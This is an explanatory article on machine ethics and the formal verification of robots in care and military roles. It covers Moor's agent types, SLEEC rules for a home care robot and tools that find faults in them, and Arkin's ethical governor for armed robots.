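# Machine ethics and the verification of autonomous robots in safety-critical roles

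## What machine ethics is, and what it means to verify a robot

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own behaviour conform to ethical norms. It grew out of philosophy and computer science, and most of its literature dates from after 2000. Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. The two fields overlap in work on robots whose mistakes can injure or kill, chiefly those used in care, war and transport.

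Suppose a robot that looks after an older woman at home finds her on the kitchen floor. It asks whether it should call for help, and she says no. She may have slipped and want a minute to get up, or she may have hit her head and be unable to judge whether she needs help. If the robot calls anyway, it overrides an adult's decision in her own home, but if it doesn't, she may die.

Engineers are already designing for this situation. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) contains a rule for a nearly identical event. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support, but it must not call if the person does not assent. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged home robot that asks the user for a response and escalates when a deadline passes.

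Older robots seldom raised such questions. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, point out that industrial robots have long been strong enough to hurt people, but they work in separate spaces that only trained staff may enter. Machines that shared space with the public, such as automatic pool cleaners, were too weak to do damage. Care robots and automated cars operate close to people and can hurt them.

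### Machine ethics and robot ethics

Robot ethics concerns how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave so that robots do as little harm as possible. Its questions include who may watch a walking camera's footage after a fall, and whether a company should sell the camera to someone who lives alone. Machine ethics concerns the robot's own conduct, which here means whether it places the call. *Machine Ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) describes robot ethics as by far the larger branch. The terms are not used consistently, though. The philosopher James Moor, whose classification the field still uses, wrote "robot ethics" for what Winfield and colleagues call machine ethics.

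Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted machines by the way ethics enters their behaviour.

- An **ethical impact agent** is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations, usually safety, in its design. Moor cites the devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. A care robot with a fixed routine that phones a nurse after every fall would also qualify.
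- An **explicit ethical agent** identifies and processes ethical information about a situation and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. A care robot that weighed the woman's refusal against signs of a head injury would be one.
- A **full ethical agent** makes such judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example, and no robot qualifies.

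Explicit agents are much rarer than impact and implicit agents, which are commonplace. In 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. One robot guards a prisoner and must decide whether to answer an attack with violence, and another interrupts a conversation between a patient and a health adviser when a medicine looks unsafe. All five had very limited ethics and ran in constrained laboratory settings, and the team described them as "certainly implicit and, arguably, explicit". That count is now out of date, because De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine ethical rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre and built a proof of concept on a real machine.

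Whether such a rule-following robot is an explicit agent depends on the definition. Under some definitions it is, because its program contains ethical premises. But its designers ranked the rule's exceptions in advance, so the robot resolves conflicts only as they had already decided. Dennis and Slavkovik report a refinement that defines an implicit agent as one that does not use its autonomy to make moral judgements, and by that test the robot looks implicit.

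The label matters because it bears on what anyone can check. Dennis and Slavkovik think implicit agents are clearly the better choice where they will do, since people can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine. They see explicit agency as the only option where the setting is too complex or unpredictable for that. Moor thought that aiming only for implicit agents was settling for too little. (Some critics would build neither.)

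### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

*Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) gave the field its usual terms for the ways to build ethics into a machine. In top-down design, people choose a moral theory or a set of rules and write it into the program, as with the rule about assent. In bottom-up design, the machine receives examples of good and bad choices, such as several hundred falls with an experienced carer's decision for each, and works out its own way to judge new ones. Hybrid design combines the two. For example, designers might fix a list of duties and let the machine learn from ethicists' verdicts which duty outweighs which. Top-down design makes behaviour predictable, but the translation into code can lose part of what people meant. A bottom-up system may learn the wrong pattern from its examples or fail on a case unlike any of them, and it often leaves a verifier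 with no written rule to check the behaviour against.

### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Suppose the makers of the woman's robot adopt the rule as it stands: call if she assents, and do not call if she doesn't.

**Verification** checks whether the robot follows this rule. The verifier compares the program, or a model of it, with the specification and looks for any circumstance in which the robot calls without assent or fails to call when assent is given. Verification does not establish whether the rule is a good one.

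**Validation** shows that the rule, and the robot built to it, are what people need and accept. This rule has a serious defect. A robot that obeyed it perfectly would leave an unconscious woman on the floor because she cannot assent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* includes a revision that permits a call when the user is unresponsive, but this requires a new capability. The robot must ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether the user answers. De Sanctis and colleagues handled validation and verification separately. They asked outside experts to comment on their rules, and they measured whether the software enforced the rules and how much time enforcement took.

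**Assurance** is the wider job of justifying confidence that the robot is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence behind each claim. Besides any proof about the rule, the case for the woman's robot would need evidence on how often the camera misses a fall, whether the microphone picks up a weak voice from the floor, and what happens when the battery is low. The designers of the four-legged robot treat what the camera and microphone detect as evidence for a risk assessment, not as confirmation of an emergency.

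**Certification** is a decision by a regulator or other authorised body that the robot meets the requirements for use. A regulator could accept the proof and still refuse the certificate, for instance because all the trials took place in single-storey flats and the maker wants to sell the robot for use in homes with stairs.

### Model checking with four states

Formal verification is verification by mathematical means. One method is to prove the desired property as a theorem about a description of the system. Another is model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a finite model to see whether a logical property always holds. Computer scientists write M ⊨ φ to mean that the model M satisfies the property φ.

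A toy model of the care robot needs only four states:

| State | What the robot does | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Moves about; has detected no fall | Patrol, or Ask if it detects a fall |
| Ask | Asks the person on the floor whether to call | Call after a yes, Wait after a no, Ask again after silence |
| Wait | Stays close and does not call | Ask |
| Call | Summons help | Patrol, once help has come |

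The makers might want to ensure that no call comes directly after a refusal. In temporal logic, the usual language for such properties, this is G(Wait → ¬X Call), where G means "always" and X means "in the next state". The model checker starts at Patrol, lists the states that can follow, then the states that can follow those, and stops when there are no new states to add. It reaches all four states and finds that Wait leads only to Ask, so the property holds.

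Another reasonable requirement is that once the robot has asked, it eventually either calls or has a refusal to respect: G(Ask → F(Call ∨ Wait)), where F means "eventually". A run can go on forever, but the robot has only four states, so an endless run must revisit some of them. The checker therefore searches for a loop that the robot can enter from Ask and that avoids both Call and Wait. It finds one because silence leads from Ask back to Ask. It returns the counterexample Patrol, Ask, Ask, Ask and so on, in which the robot in the kitchen keeps repeating its question to an unconscious woman.

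Making silence lead to Call fixes the fault. Ask can then be followed only by Call or Wait, and both properties hold on every run of the model. Testers could easily have missed the fault if every volunteer on the floor had answered the question.

The checker cannot determine whether silence should count as a reason to call, which is a matter for validation. It also takes silence as given, whereas a real robot has to infer it from a microphone. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that work in machine ethics generally assumes, but seldom states, that the ethical reasoner will receive the complex and sometimes subtle information it needs. Realistic models also have vastly more than four states, so checking them can take much longer. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, cites a proof about an unmanned aircraft in which four properties took four days to check.

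### What the surveys of 2020 found

Two surveys from 2020 describe the field's first two decades. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, some of them robots and many only software. The team found the papers by searching eight databases and following up related work until no new papers met their criteria. They classified each by its type of ethical theory, its non-technical choices (such as top-down or bottom-up design, and how the builders evaluated the result), and its technology. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged the ethical theory. The team also sent its classifications to 45 of the original authors. Eighteen replied, and 12 of those proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor.

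| Type of theory | What would settle the case of the fallen woman | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | A rule or duty, such as respect for a refusal | 15 |
| Consequentialist | The expected results of calling and of not calling | 9 |
| Particularist | The details of this fall, judged case by case | 2 |
| Hybrid | Two or more theories in combination | 12 |
| Configurable | Whichever theory the person deploying the system selects | 4 |
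| Ambiguous | No theory that the reviewers could pin down | 8 |

The column adds up to 50 because one paper describes both a deontological and a consequentialist system. No machine used virtue ethics alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning character traits into something a program can apply.

The figures on evaluation are more troubling. Over half of the papers reported no evaluation or an informal one, such as a few example scenarios with reasonable-looking results. The rest split about evenly between tests and formal proofs, so at most a dozen or so papers fell into each group. The tests compared the machine's output with the opinions of lay people, the opinions of experts, or the law. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the proofs assume a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. They also found no benchmarks and no consensus on the correct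 output. Only about a quarter of the papers used a robot, real or simulated.

Nallur reached a similar view by comparing ten implementations in detail. He found no agreement on which ethical theory to implement, which technique to use, or how to validate the result. Three of the ten had been tested in user studies and five in simulations. Four had neither, though one of those relied on model checking. Lacking a better test, most builders tried their machines on philosophers' dilemmas such as the runaway trolley, and counted it a success if the machine resolved the dilemma as intended. Nallur was uneasy about this practice but expected it to continue until someone proposed another objective test.

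The engineering has advanced since both surveys. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2024 workshop of 30 specialists and discusses 11 case studies, including a domestic robot whose decision rules researchers model-checked and a robotic arm for catching space debris. The debris project had 20 formal requirements, which its team checked with proofs, run-time monitors, simulation and a physical testbed. Tests on the physical testbed exposed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. Few of the machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had been checked nearly as thoroughly.

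Even so, Farrell and colleagues write that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". The field still lacks shared benchmarks, six years after Tolmeijer and colleagues asked for them. There is also no agreed way to combine a proof about one component, a simulation of another and a field trial of the whole into a single argument that a regulator could accept. Existing standards are poorly suited to machines that learn, adapt and work in open surroundings. The workshop's roadmap puts curated benchmark cases within the next ten years and broad regulatory acceptance more than twenty years away. This is one group of specialists' assessment of autonomous systems in general, including but not limited to ethical behaviour, so it does not update the 2020 figures. Their assessment still deserves weight because they build and verify such systems and have good reason to advertise progress.

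### From norm to certificate

Showing that the woman's robot behaves ethically takes several steps, and an error in any of them carries through to the rest. First, someone must decide what respect for a refusal requires of a carer, just as others have decided what the laws of war require of a soldier and what traffic law requires of a driver. Engineers then turn this norm into a rule that a machine can evaluate. The decision layer, the software that chooses what the robot does next, selects an action under that rule, and a proof can show that it selects correctly for every input the model allows. Because a real kitchen will sooner or later depart from the model, enforcement software monitors the robot and intervenes when it is about to break the rule. Testers then try the robot with people, who may reject behaviour that passed every proof. Finally, a regulator must decide whether all this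 evidence is enough to certify the robot for use in her home.

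## Writing the norms of care as rules a robot can follow

Carers in England work under written norms, and a robot that does part of their job will face the same expectations. Regulations require care providers to protect the privacy, autonomy and independence of the people they look after. Professional guidance adds that carers should let those people choose their support, treat them with compassion, respect their identity and help them keep to a religious way of life. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) groups these norms under dignity and lists what they could mean for a robot. The robot might address a user as Professor or Rabbi, leave doors open for someone who has trouble moving about, help with religious vestments, and let a person who likes making her own tea do so. Care robots must also avoid harm and provide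 help when someone needs it.

These expectations conflict in ordinary situations. A camera that can detect a fall also records whatever else happens in the room. A robot that dresses people should keep the curtains closed for privacy, but Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* that a claustrophobic patient may insist on having them open. When a robot gives medicine, respecting autonomy can conflict with preventing harm, and Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) add in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* that the right course depends on how urgent the medicine is.

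### From a principle to a rule

A programmer cannot implement "dignity" directly, so Townsend and colleagues propose a procedure with five stages. A group of stakeholders first identifies the relevant principles, then matches them to the robot's capabilities and writes preliminary rules. The group next checks the rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural concerns, finds and resolves conflicts, and finally refines the rules by adding exceptions. The rules are called SLEEC rules, after the initials of the five kinds of concern. Townsend and colleagues don't expect to build empathy into a machine, but they want its designers to have it. They describe the procedure as a proof of concept that sets aside many questions of feasibility.

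*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, by Radu Calinescu and colleagues, applies a later version of this procedure to a home robot from the ALMI project. The robot has wheels and an arm, and its user has mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its two tasks are to help cook a simple pasta dish and to call emergency support after a fall or a fire. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

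The team starts with the robot's capabilities, because they determine which norms matter. A camera raises privacy questions. A robot that can recognise that someone is unwell also needs a way to summon help, because a duty of care then applies. The team then collects principles from sources such as the UNESCO and OECD recommendations on AI, data protection law, standards such as BS 8611 on the ethical design of robots, professional codes, religious doctrine and public opinion.

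The next step is to find a **proxy** for each principle, something observable that can stand in for it. The ALMI robot uses assent as a proxy for autonomy, because no sensor can detect autonomy but speech recognition can detect whether a person agrees to a call. Much can go wrong at this step, because a proxy may not match its principle. A person with dementia, for example, may say yes to everything.

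The stakeholders write **rules** only after this. Sometimes a rule needs a capability that the robot lacks, or a capability causes a problem that no rule can fix, and the team has to change the design. If the team can't find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues think it should cancel the robot, and they count this as a good outcome.

### The form of a rule

The ALMI rule about meals shows the main parts of the notation:

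```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
  unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

Capitalized names are events, which happen at an instant, and lowercase names are measures, which the robot can query at any time. "When" introduces the trigger, an event that may be combined with a condition on the measures. "Within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" supplies a fallback if the deadline is missed. "Unless" introduces a defeater, which cancels the default response or replaces it. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that defeaters let a rule give one principle priority in some contexts and limit it in others. A response can also be a prohibition, such as not calling for four minutes, which needs a time limit so that it doesn't disable the action permanently.

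Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues developed this language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists (*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, 2025). These collaborators strongly preferred it to the if-then-else form that programmers use, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

A rule with several exceptions is also where misreadings are likely. Getir Yaman and colleagues give an example for a firefighting drone:

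```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

The alarm warns people that the drone is filming. Sounding it right next to someone is antisocial, so in that case the drone goes home. But a temperature above 35 °C suggests a fire, which outweighs worries about filming a bystander, so the rule then imposes no obligation.

| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | What the rule requires |
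|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing |

Suppose a rule has a default response R₀ and exceptions with conditions c₁ to cₙ and responses R₁ to Rₙ. Later exceptions override earlier ones, so the robot finds the largest k for which cₖ is true and performs Rₖ. If no condition is true, it performs R₀. If exception k has no response, the rule lapses.

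Not everyone reads "unless" this way. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate SLEEC rules into ordinary propositional logic, and in their translation a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones are true as well. Their example comes from a nursing home. When the user asks, the robot opens the curtains, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Write a for the request, d for dressed, h for highly distressed, o for the obligation to open, n for the obligation not to open and s for the obligation to explain. The rule becomes:

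(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The two readings agree about the curtains, because a dressed user gets open curtains whether distressed or not. They differ about the drone in the last row of the table, where nobody is nearby on a very hot day. Under Troquard and colleagues' reading, the drone must sound its alarm. They mention the alternative in a footnote, and either reading is defensible. The danger is that a lawyer approves a rule under one reading and an engineer loads it into a tool that uses the other.

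### Conditions that come in degrees

The curtain rule also depends on whether someone is "highly distressed", which is a matter of degree. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, handle such conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Their robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. It rates each of the three vital signs as low, medium or high to some degree, so that a pulse can be partly medium and partly high, and it sorts age into young, middle-aged and old in the same way. Every combination of ratings points to a level of distress Dᵢ, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. A combination gets a weight wᵢ equal to its weakest match with the readings, and the overall score is the weighted average:

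D\* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the score is above 0.6, the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains even though she is undressed. In the example, the score is 0.635.

This makes the condition computable, but not necessarily correct. If only the medium and high levels applied, a score of 0.635 would put 55% of the weight on medium and 45% on high, so another designer could reasonably have set the threshold higher. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with a worked case, not with readings from distressed people. A fast pulse and a high temperature could also mean that the user has a fever. The method does make the threshold explicit, so a doctor can dispute it.

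Being dressed is defined similarly, but the user sets the values. With 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt and a threshold of 0.8, the two garments together count as dressed, while one sock and a hat do not. This seems a better use of the technique, since the user is the best judge of how much clothing she wants on when the curtains open.

### The fall and the smoke alarm

Neither of ALMI's two emergency rules contains a vague word, and together they still fail.

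| Rule | Trigger | Default response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | The smoke detector sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Fall | The robot detects a person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

Suppose the user falls at minute f and refuses a call, and the smoke detector sounds later, at minute s. The smoke rule requires a call at some point between s and s + 2, and the fall rule forbids any call between f and f + 4. The robot cannot obey both if the first period lies entirely inside the second, which means s + 2 ≤ f + 4, or s − f ≤ 2. The rules therefore conflict whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall.

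If she falls at 12:00 and the fire alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03 but may not call until after 12:04. If the alarm sounds at 12:03, the robot can follow both rules by calling between 12:04 and 12:05, although waiting a minute to call during a fire is undesirable. These figures use the four-minute ban in the published table of rules. The accompanying text gives three minutes, which would shorten the period in which an alarm makes the rules conflict to one minute.

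The events can also happen in the reverse order. If the alarm sounds first, and the user then falls and refuses before the robot has called, the ban covers all the time left before the deadline. Under the original rules, this happens after any such fall within two minutes after the alarm.

Calinescu and colleagues fix the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the robot then has at least a minute in which it may call. The rules still conflict if the alarm precedes the fall by between one and two minutes and the robot hasn't called yet. For example, if the alarm sounds at 12:00 and the user, hurrying to the stove, slips at 12:01:30 and says she doesn't want help, the call is due by 12:02 but the ban runs until 12:02:30. This sequence is plausible because alarms make people hurry. A robot that called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid the conflict,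 but the smoke rule allows it two minutes. Adding a final exception to the fall rule for an alarm that is already sounding would resolve the conflict, because the last true condition takes precedence.

The shorter ban also weakens a conscious adult's refusal, which now binds the robot for one minute instead of four. After that minute, no rule stops the robot from calling.

The second fault concerns the unconscious user from the first section, who cannot assent. It arises because the measure of assent is either true or false, and "false" covers both refusal and silence. The repaired rule applies the ban only to a user who is responsive and does not assent.

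| State of the person on the floor | Original fall rule | Repaired fall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Awake and refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Unconscious | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The repaired rule passes this test but fails in a harder case. Suppose the woman answers clearly, refuses help, and loses consciousness two minutes later, as can happen after a head injury. In the semantics that Feng and colleagues define, the robot evaluates a rule's conditions when the rule is triggered. At that moment she was awake and refusing help, so the exception replaced the duty to call. The ban has since expired, but the duty does not return, so no rule requires the robot to call unless the fall detector reports her again. A separate rule triggered by loss of responsiveness would cover this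 case.

Timing is a related difficulty, which Calinescu and colleagues list among the open problems. The language treats every measure as a question with an immediate answer, but the robot has to wait for the user's reply, and someone must decide how many seconds of silence count as unresponsive. Consent may hold for days or weeks, whereas a robot's sensing and decision cycles take fractions of a second, so engineers must also decide how often the robot should recheck each measure.

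### Checking a ruleset for faults

People can find such faults by hand in two rules, but the full ALMI set has 39, so researchers have built tools to look for these faults. The tools work with traces, which are timed records of events and the values of the robot's measures. Let L(R) be the set of all traces that obey every rule in the ruleset R. We can then define four kinds of fault fairly exactly.

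- **Conflict.** The robot has broken no rule so far, but every possible continuation breaks one. The fall followed by the smoke alarm is an example. Feng and colleagues call this a situational conflict, and they reserve the term "vacuous conflict" for a rule that nobody could ever trigger without a violation.
- **Redundancy.** Removing a rule r allows no new behaviour: L(R∖r) ⊆ L(R). Redundant rules do no immediate harm, but they make a ruleset harder to review, and a later edit to one copy can create an inconsistency.
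- **Insufficiency.** The robot can obey every rule and still do something undesirable. If c describes the undesirable behaviour, then L(R) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅. For example, the smoke and fall rules would let the robot leave the room while the user lies on the floor.
- **Over-restrictiveness.** The rules exclude something that the robot is supposed to do. If p describes the desired behaviour, then L(R) ∩ L(p) = ∅. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It will be gone after 25 minutes at the latest, so it can never stay with the user for half an hour.

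Two families of tools search for these faults. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, which translates each rule into a process algebra, a notation for systems that interact step by step. In this notation, an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker then compares the rules two at a time and reports pairs that conflict or in which one rule makes the other unnecessary. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose this notation partly because engineers can reuse it to check a robot's design against the rules.

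The second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the ruleset into a single formula of first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether any trace satisfies it. To test for insufficiency, for instance, it combines the rules with a description of the undesirable behaviour. If the solver finds a trace, the tool displays it as an example of what could go wrong. When the solver proves that no trace exists, as it does for a redundant or over-restrictive rule, the tool works back through the proof and highlights the clauses responsible.

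The difference matters when a fault involves three or more rules. Imagine a robot with these rules about curtains:

1. When the user asks for open curtains, signal that they should open, unless the user is underdressed.
2. When the signal comes, open the curtains within 20 minutes.
3. When the user asks for open curtains, open them within 30 minutes, unless the user is underdressed.

The third rule is redundant because the first two together guarantee open curtains within 20 minutes. Neither guarantees this alone, so comparing rules in pairs misses the redundancy, but checking the whole ruleset finds it.

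That check can miss conflicts too, so a clean result doesn't prove that a ruleset is free of them. Feng and colleagues show that it can miss conflicts in which one duty forces a later event, which then triggers a ban that blocks another duty. They left these chains for future work.

### What the checks found

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including the ALMI robot, a dressing robot, a hospital triage system, a forest drone and two systems for automated cars. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules between them and reviewed the rules by hand before the tool analysed them. The analysis took under a minute for each ruleset.

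| Fault | Genuine cases in the nine rulesets |
|---|---|
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |

This comes to 68 faults, plus six warnings that the rule-writers judged spurious, but the published totals differ. The abstract gives 62, the table of repairs adds up to 63, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. On any of these counts, the rules had at least one fault for every six rules after a careful manual review.

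The conflicts were easy to overlook. Each involved two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three of a system's 20 to 33 measures. The ALMI ruleset had three conflicts and one insufficiency, although its system was the only one of the nine that Feng and colleagues classed as deployed.

The same study found no over-restrictive rule in the ALMI set, yet Calinescu and colleagues later used the same approach to find the ban on calling for help when a person is unconscious. This is probably because the tool can test rules only against purposes that someone has written down. It cannot check whether an unresponsive user gets help until someone thinks to include that purpose.

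The evidence is also limited because all eight rule-writers were co-authors of the study, though Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the people who built the tool. Kolyakov and colleagues tested a newer version with four practitioners. All four resolved faults faster with it than with the old one, but the sample is too small to show much, and some of the gain came from an auto-complete feature. The tools clearly find real faults in real rulesets, but it is unknown how much they would help a team of nurses and relatives without a logician.

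### Who chooses the rules, and when they are complete

None of these tools can determine whether a refusal should hold for one minute or four. Townsend and colleagues want ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others to settle such questions together. They think discussion gives the resulting rules legitimacy but may not produce agreement, since people who keep talking sometimes discover that they disagree more deeply than they had thought. They also reject the idea that a machine could settle the matter, because the losing side would then dispute the machine's authority. They expect dialogue to resolve some hard conflicts but think people may have to live with the rest.

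That is honest, but a robot still has to do something when the user refuses. If the group cannot agree, somebody must choose a default, and the procedure doesn't specify who. It therefore matters a great deal who is in the group. Calinescu and colleagues list users and regulators among the proper participants, and future users and carers helped to choose ALMI's tasks. But the eight people who wrote the rules for the nine case studies took part as academics and professionals. None took part as a care-home resident, a relative or a nurse, although these are the people with most at stake in how long a refusal lasts.

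An older objection, from Alan Turing, is that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. The case studies support this on a small scale. The tool found at least one insufficiency in each of the nine rulesets, and insufficiencies made up more than half of all faults. The most common repair, at 60%, was to add another rule.

SLEEC rules have a narrower purpose than the rulebook Turing had in mind. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that they govern how a robot responds to particular conditions and leave its overall goals to other software. A ruleset can therefore be useful without describing everything the robot does. But where no rule applies, the other software acts without any ethical constraint from the ruleset.

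Calinescu and colleagues accept Turing's point and take it to show how hard it is to judge when a ruleset is sufficient. They call for systematic ways of finding exceptions, better methods for agreeing on which values take priority, and formal criteria for when to stop, though they don't propose a stopping criterion. They would also like robots to adapt to the norms of a particular user after delivery, but admit that nobody yet knows how to do this while keeping the guarantees established beforehand. For now, a team can show that its rules prevent every bad outcome on its list, but cannot test whether the list is long enough.

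## Military robots and the laws of war

Existing treaties cover armed robots, whereas the designers of a care robot must write most of its rules themselves. The main treaty on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but, like most military powers, accepts its basic duties.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must assume they are. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Both duties require precautions. Attackers must verify the target, choose the weapon and method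 that spare civilians most, and call off the attack if the situation changes.

Some of this suits a computer well, and some of it hardly at all.

| Duty | What a program could evaluate | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether a building is on a list of protected sites | Whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender |
| Proportionality | How far the blast will reach and roughly how many people are inside that area | Whether that much harm is excessive for this advantage |
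| Precautions | Which available weapon has the smallest blast | Whether another hour of watching is feasible, and whether what has changed is a reason to stop |

Courts have not set a numerical threshold for "excessive" civilian harm. In the Galić case of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Judges can apply that test to a commander afterwards, but it does not specify a calculation that a programmer could implement.

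### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to build these duties into an armed robot. The US Army funded the work, and Arkin set out the design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The design includes a "governor," named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the decision layer and the weapon and works in five steps.

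1. The decision layer proposes an action. If the action involves lethal force, it must pass through the governor.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, for example that the target is an enemy vehicle and that it stands inside the permitted zone.
3. It tests these statements against a list of prohibitions, which people have drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire). A single violation blocks the action.
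4. It then looks for an obligation to use force. The laws of war do not oblige anyone to kill a particular person, so obligations come from the rules of engagement and the mission orders. If none applies, the governor blocks the action.
5. Finally it searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions. It looks for a combination that is likely to destroy the target, does the least collateral damage, and stays within the damage allowed for a target of that importance. If it finds one, it gives permission to fire.

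In simplified notation, let E be the set of statements from step 2, C(w) the expected civilian harm from firing option w, and L(m) the most harm allowed for a target of military importance m. Then:

permission ⇔ (no prohibition applies in E) ∧ (some obligation applies in E) ∧ (there is a w with C(w) ≤ L(m))

All three conditions must be met, so the robot holds fire by default. SLEEC rules have the opposite default, allowing a robot to take any action where no rule applies. Arkin's default is the sensible one for a weapon, because a gap in the list of obligations then leads to a missed target rather than a death. A gap in the list of prohibitions is still dangerous. The governor considers outcomes only after an action has passed the rules, whereas a consequence engine compares the predicted outcomes of all the robot's options.

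Before a mission, a separate component called the responsibility advisor shows the operator which obligations and prohibitions are active and where they come from. It also prompts named individuals to accept responsibility for authorizing the robot to use force. During the mission, it handles overrides. An operator can stop an attack at once, but overruling the governor's refusal requires two keys. It is disputed whether signing before the mission makes someone truly responsible for what happens later.

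Arkin also designed an "ethical adaptor" that reacts after a strike. If the damage exceeds what the robot predicted, the adaptor raises a variable modelled on guilt. When the variable passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of some or all of its weapons for the rest of the mission.

### What the demonstrations tested

Arkin's team ran the governor in simulation. The best-known scenario is based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when US forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral but did not fire because their rules prohibited attacking a cemetery. In the simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The decision layer proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because attacks on cemeteries are prohibited. In other encounters, where force was allowed, the software also had to choose a weapon and an aim point that limited damage to nearby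 buildings.

These runs showed that the logic works as designed. Given correct statements about the scene, the software blocked what the rules forbade and picked the less destructive of the lawful options. Because the rules are explicit, a verifier could prove that this holds for every combination of inputs.

But the governor received the hardest judgments as inputs. The simulation labelled the people in the cemetery as enemy fighters, and humans had set the importance of each target and the damage allowed for it. No one in the simulation wore a disguise or tried to surrender. The demonstrations also covered only a handful of scenarios and did not compare the governor's decisions with those of soldiers in the same situations.

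### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that robots need not be perfect, only better than soldiers, and that soldiers behave worse than people like to think. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported having mistreated civilians.

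A robot would lack several causes of such behaviour. It has no fear or desire for revenge, and it can wait when unsure because it need not shoot first to save itself. It can also combine more sources of information than a person under fire. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to their expectations, which a robot need not do, and that a robot could record and report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

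The survey is good evidence for this argument's premise that soldiers fall short, but it provides no evidence of how a robot would have done in their place.

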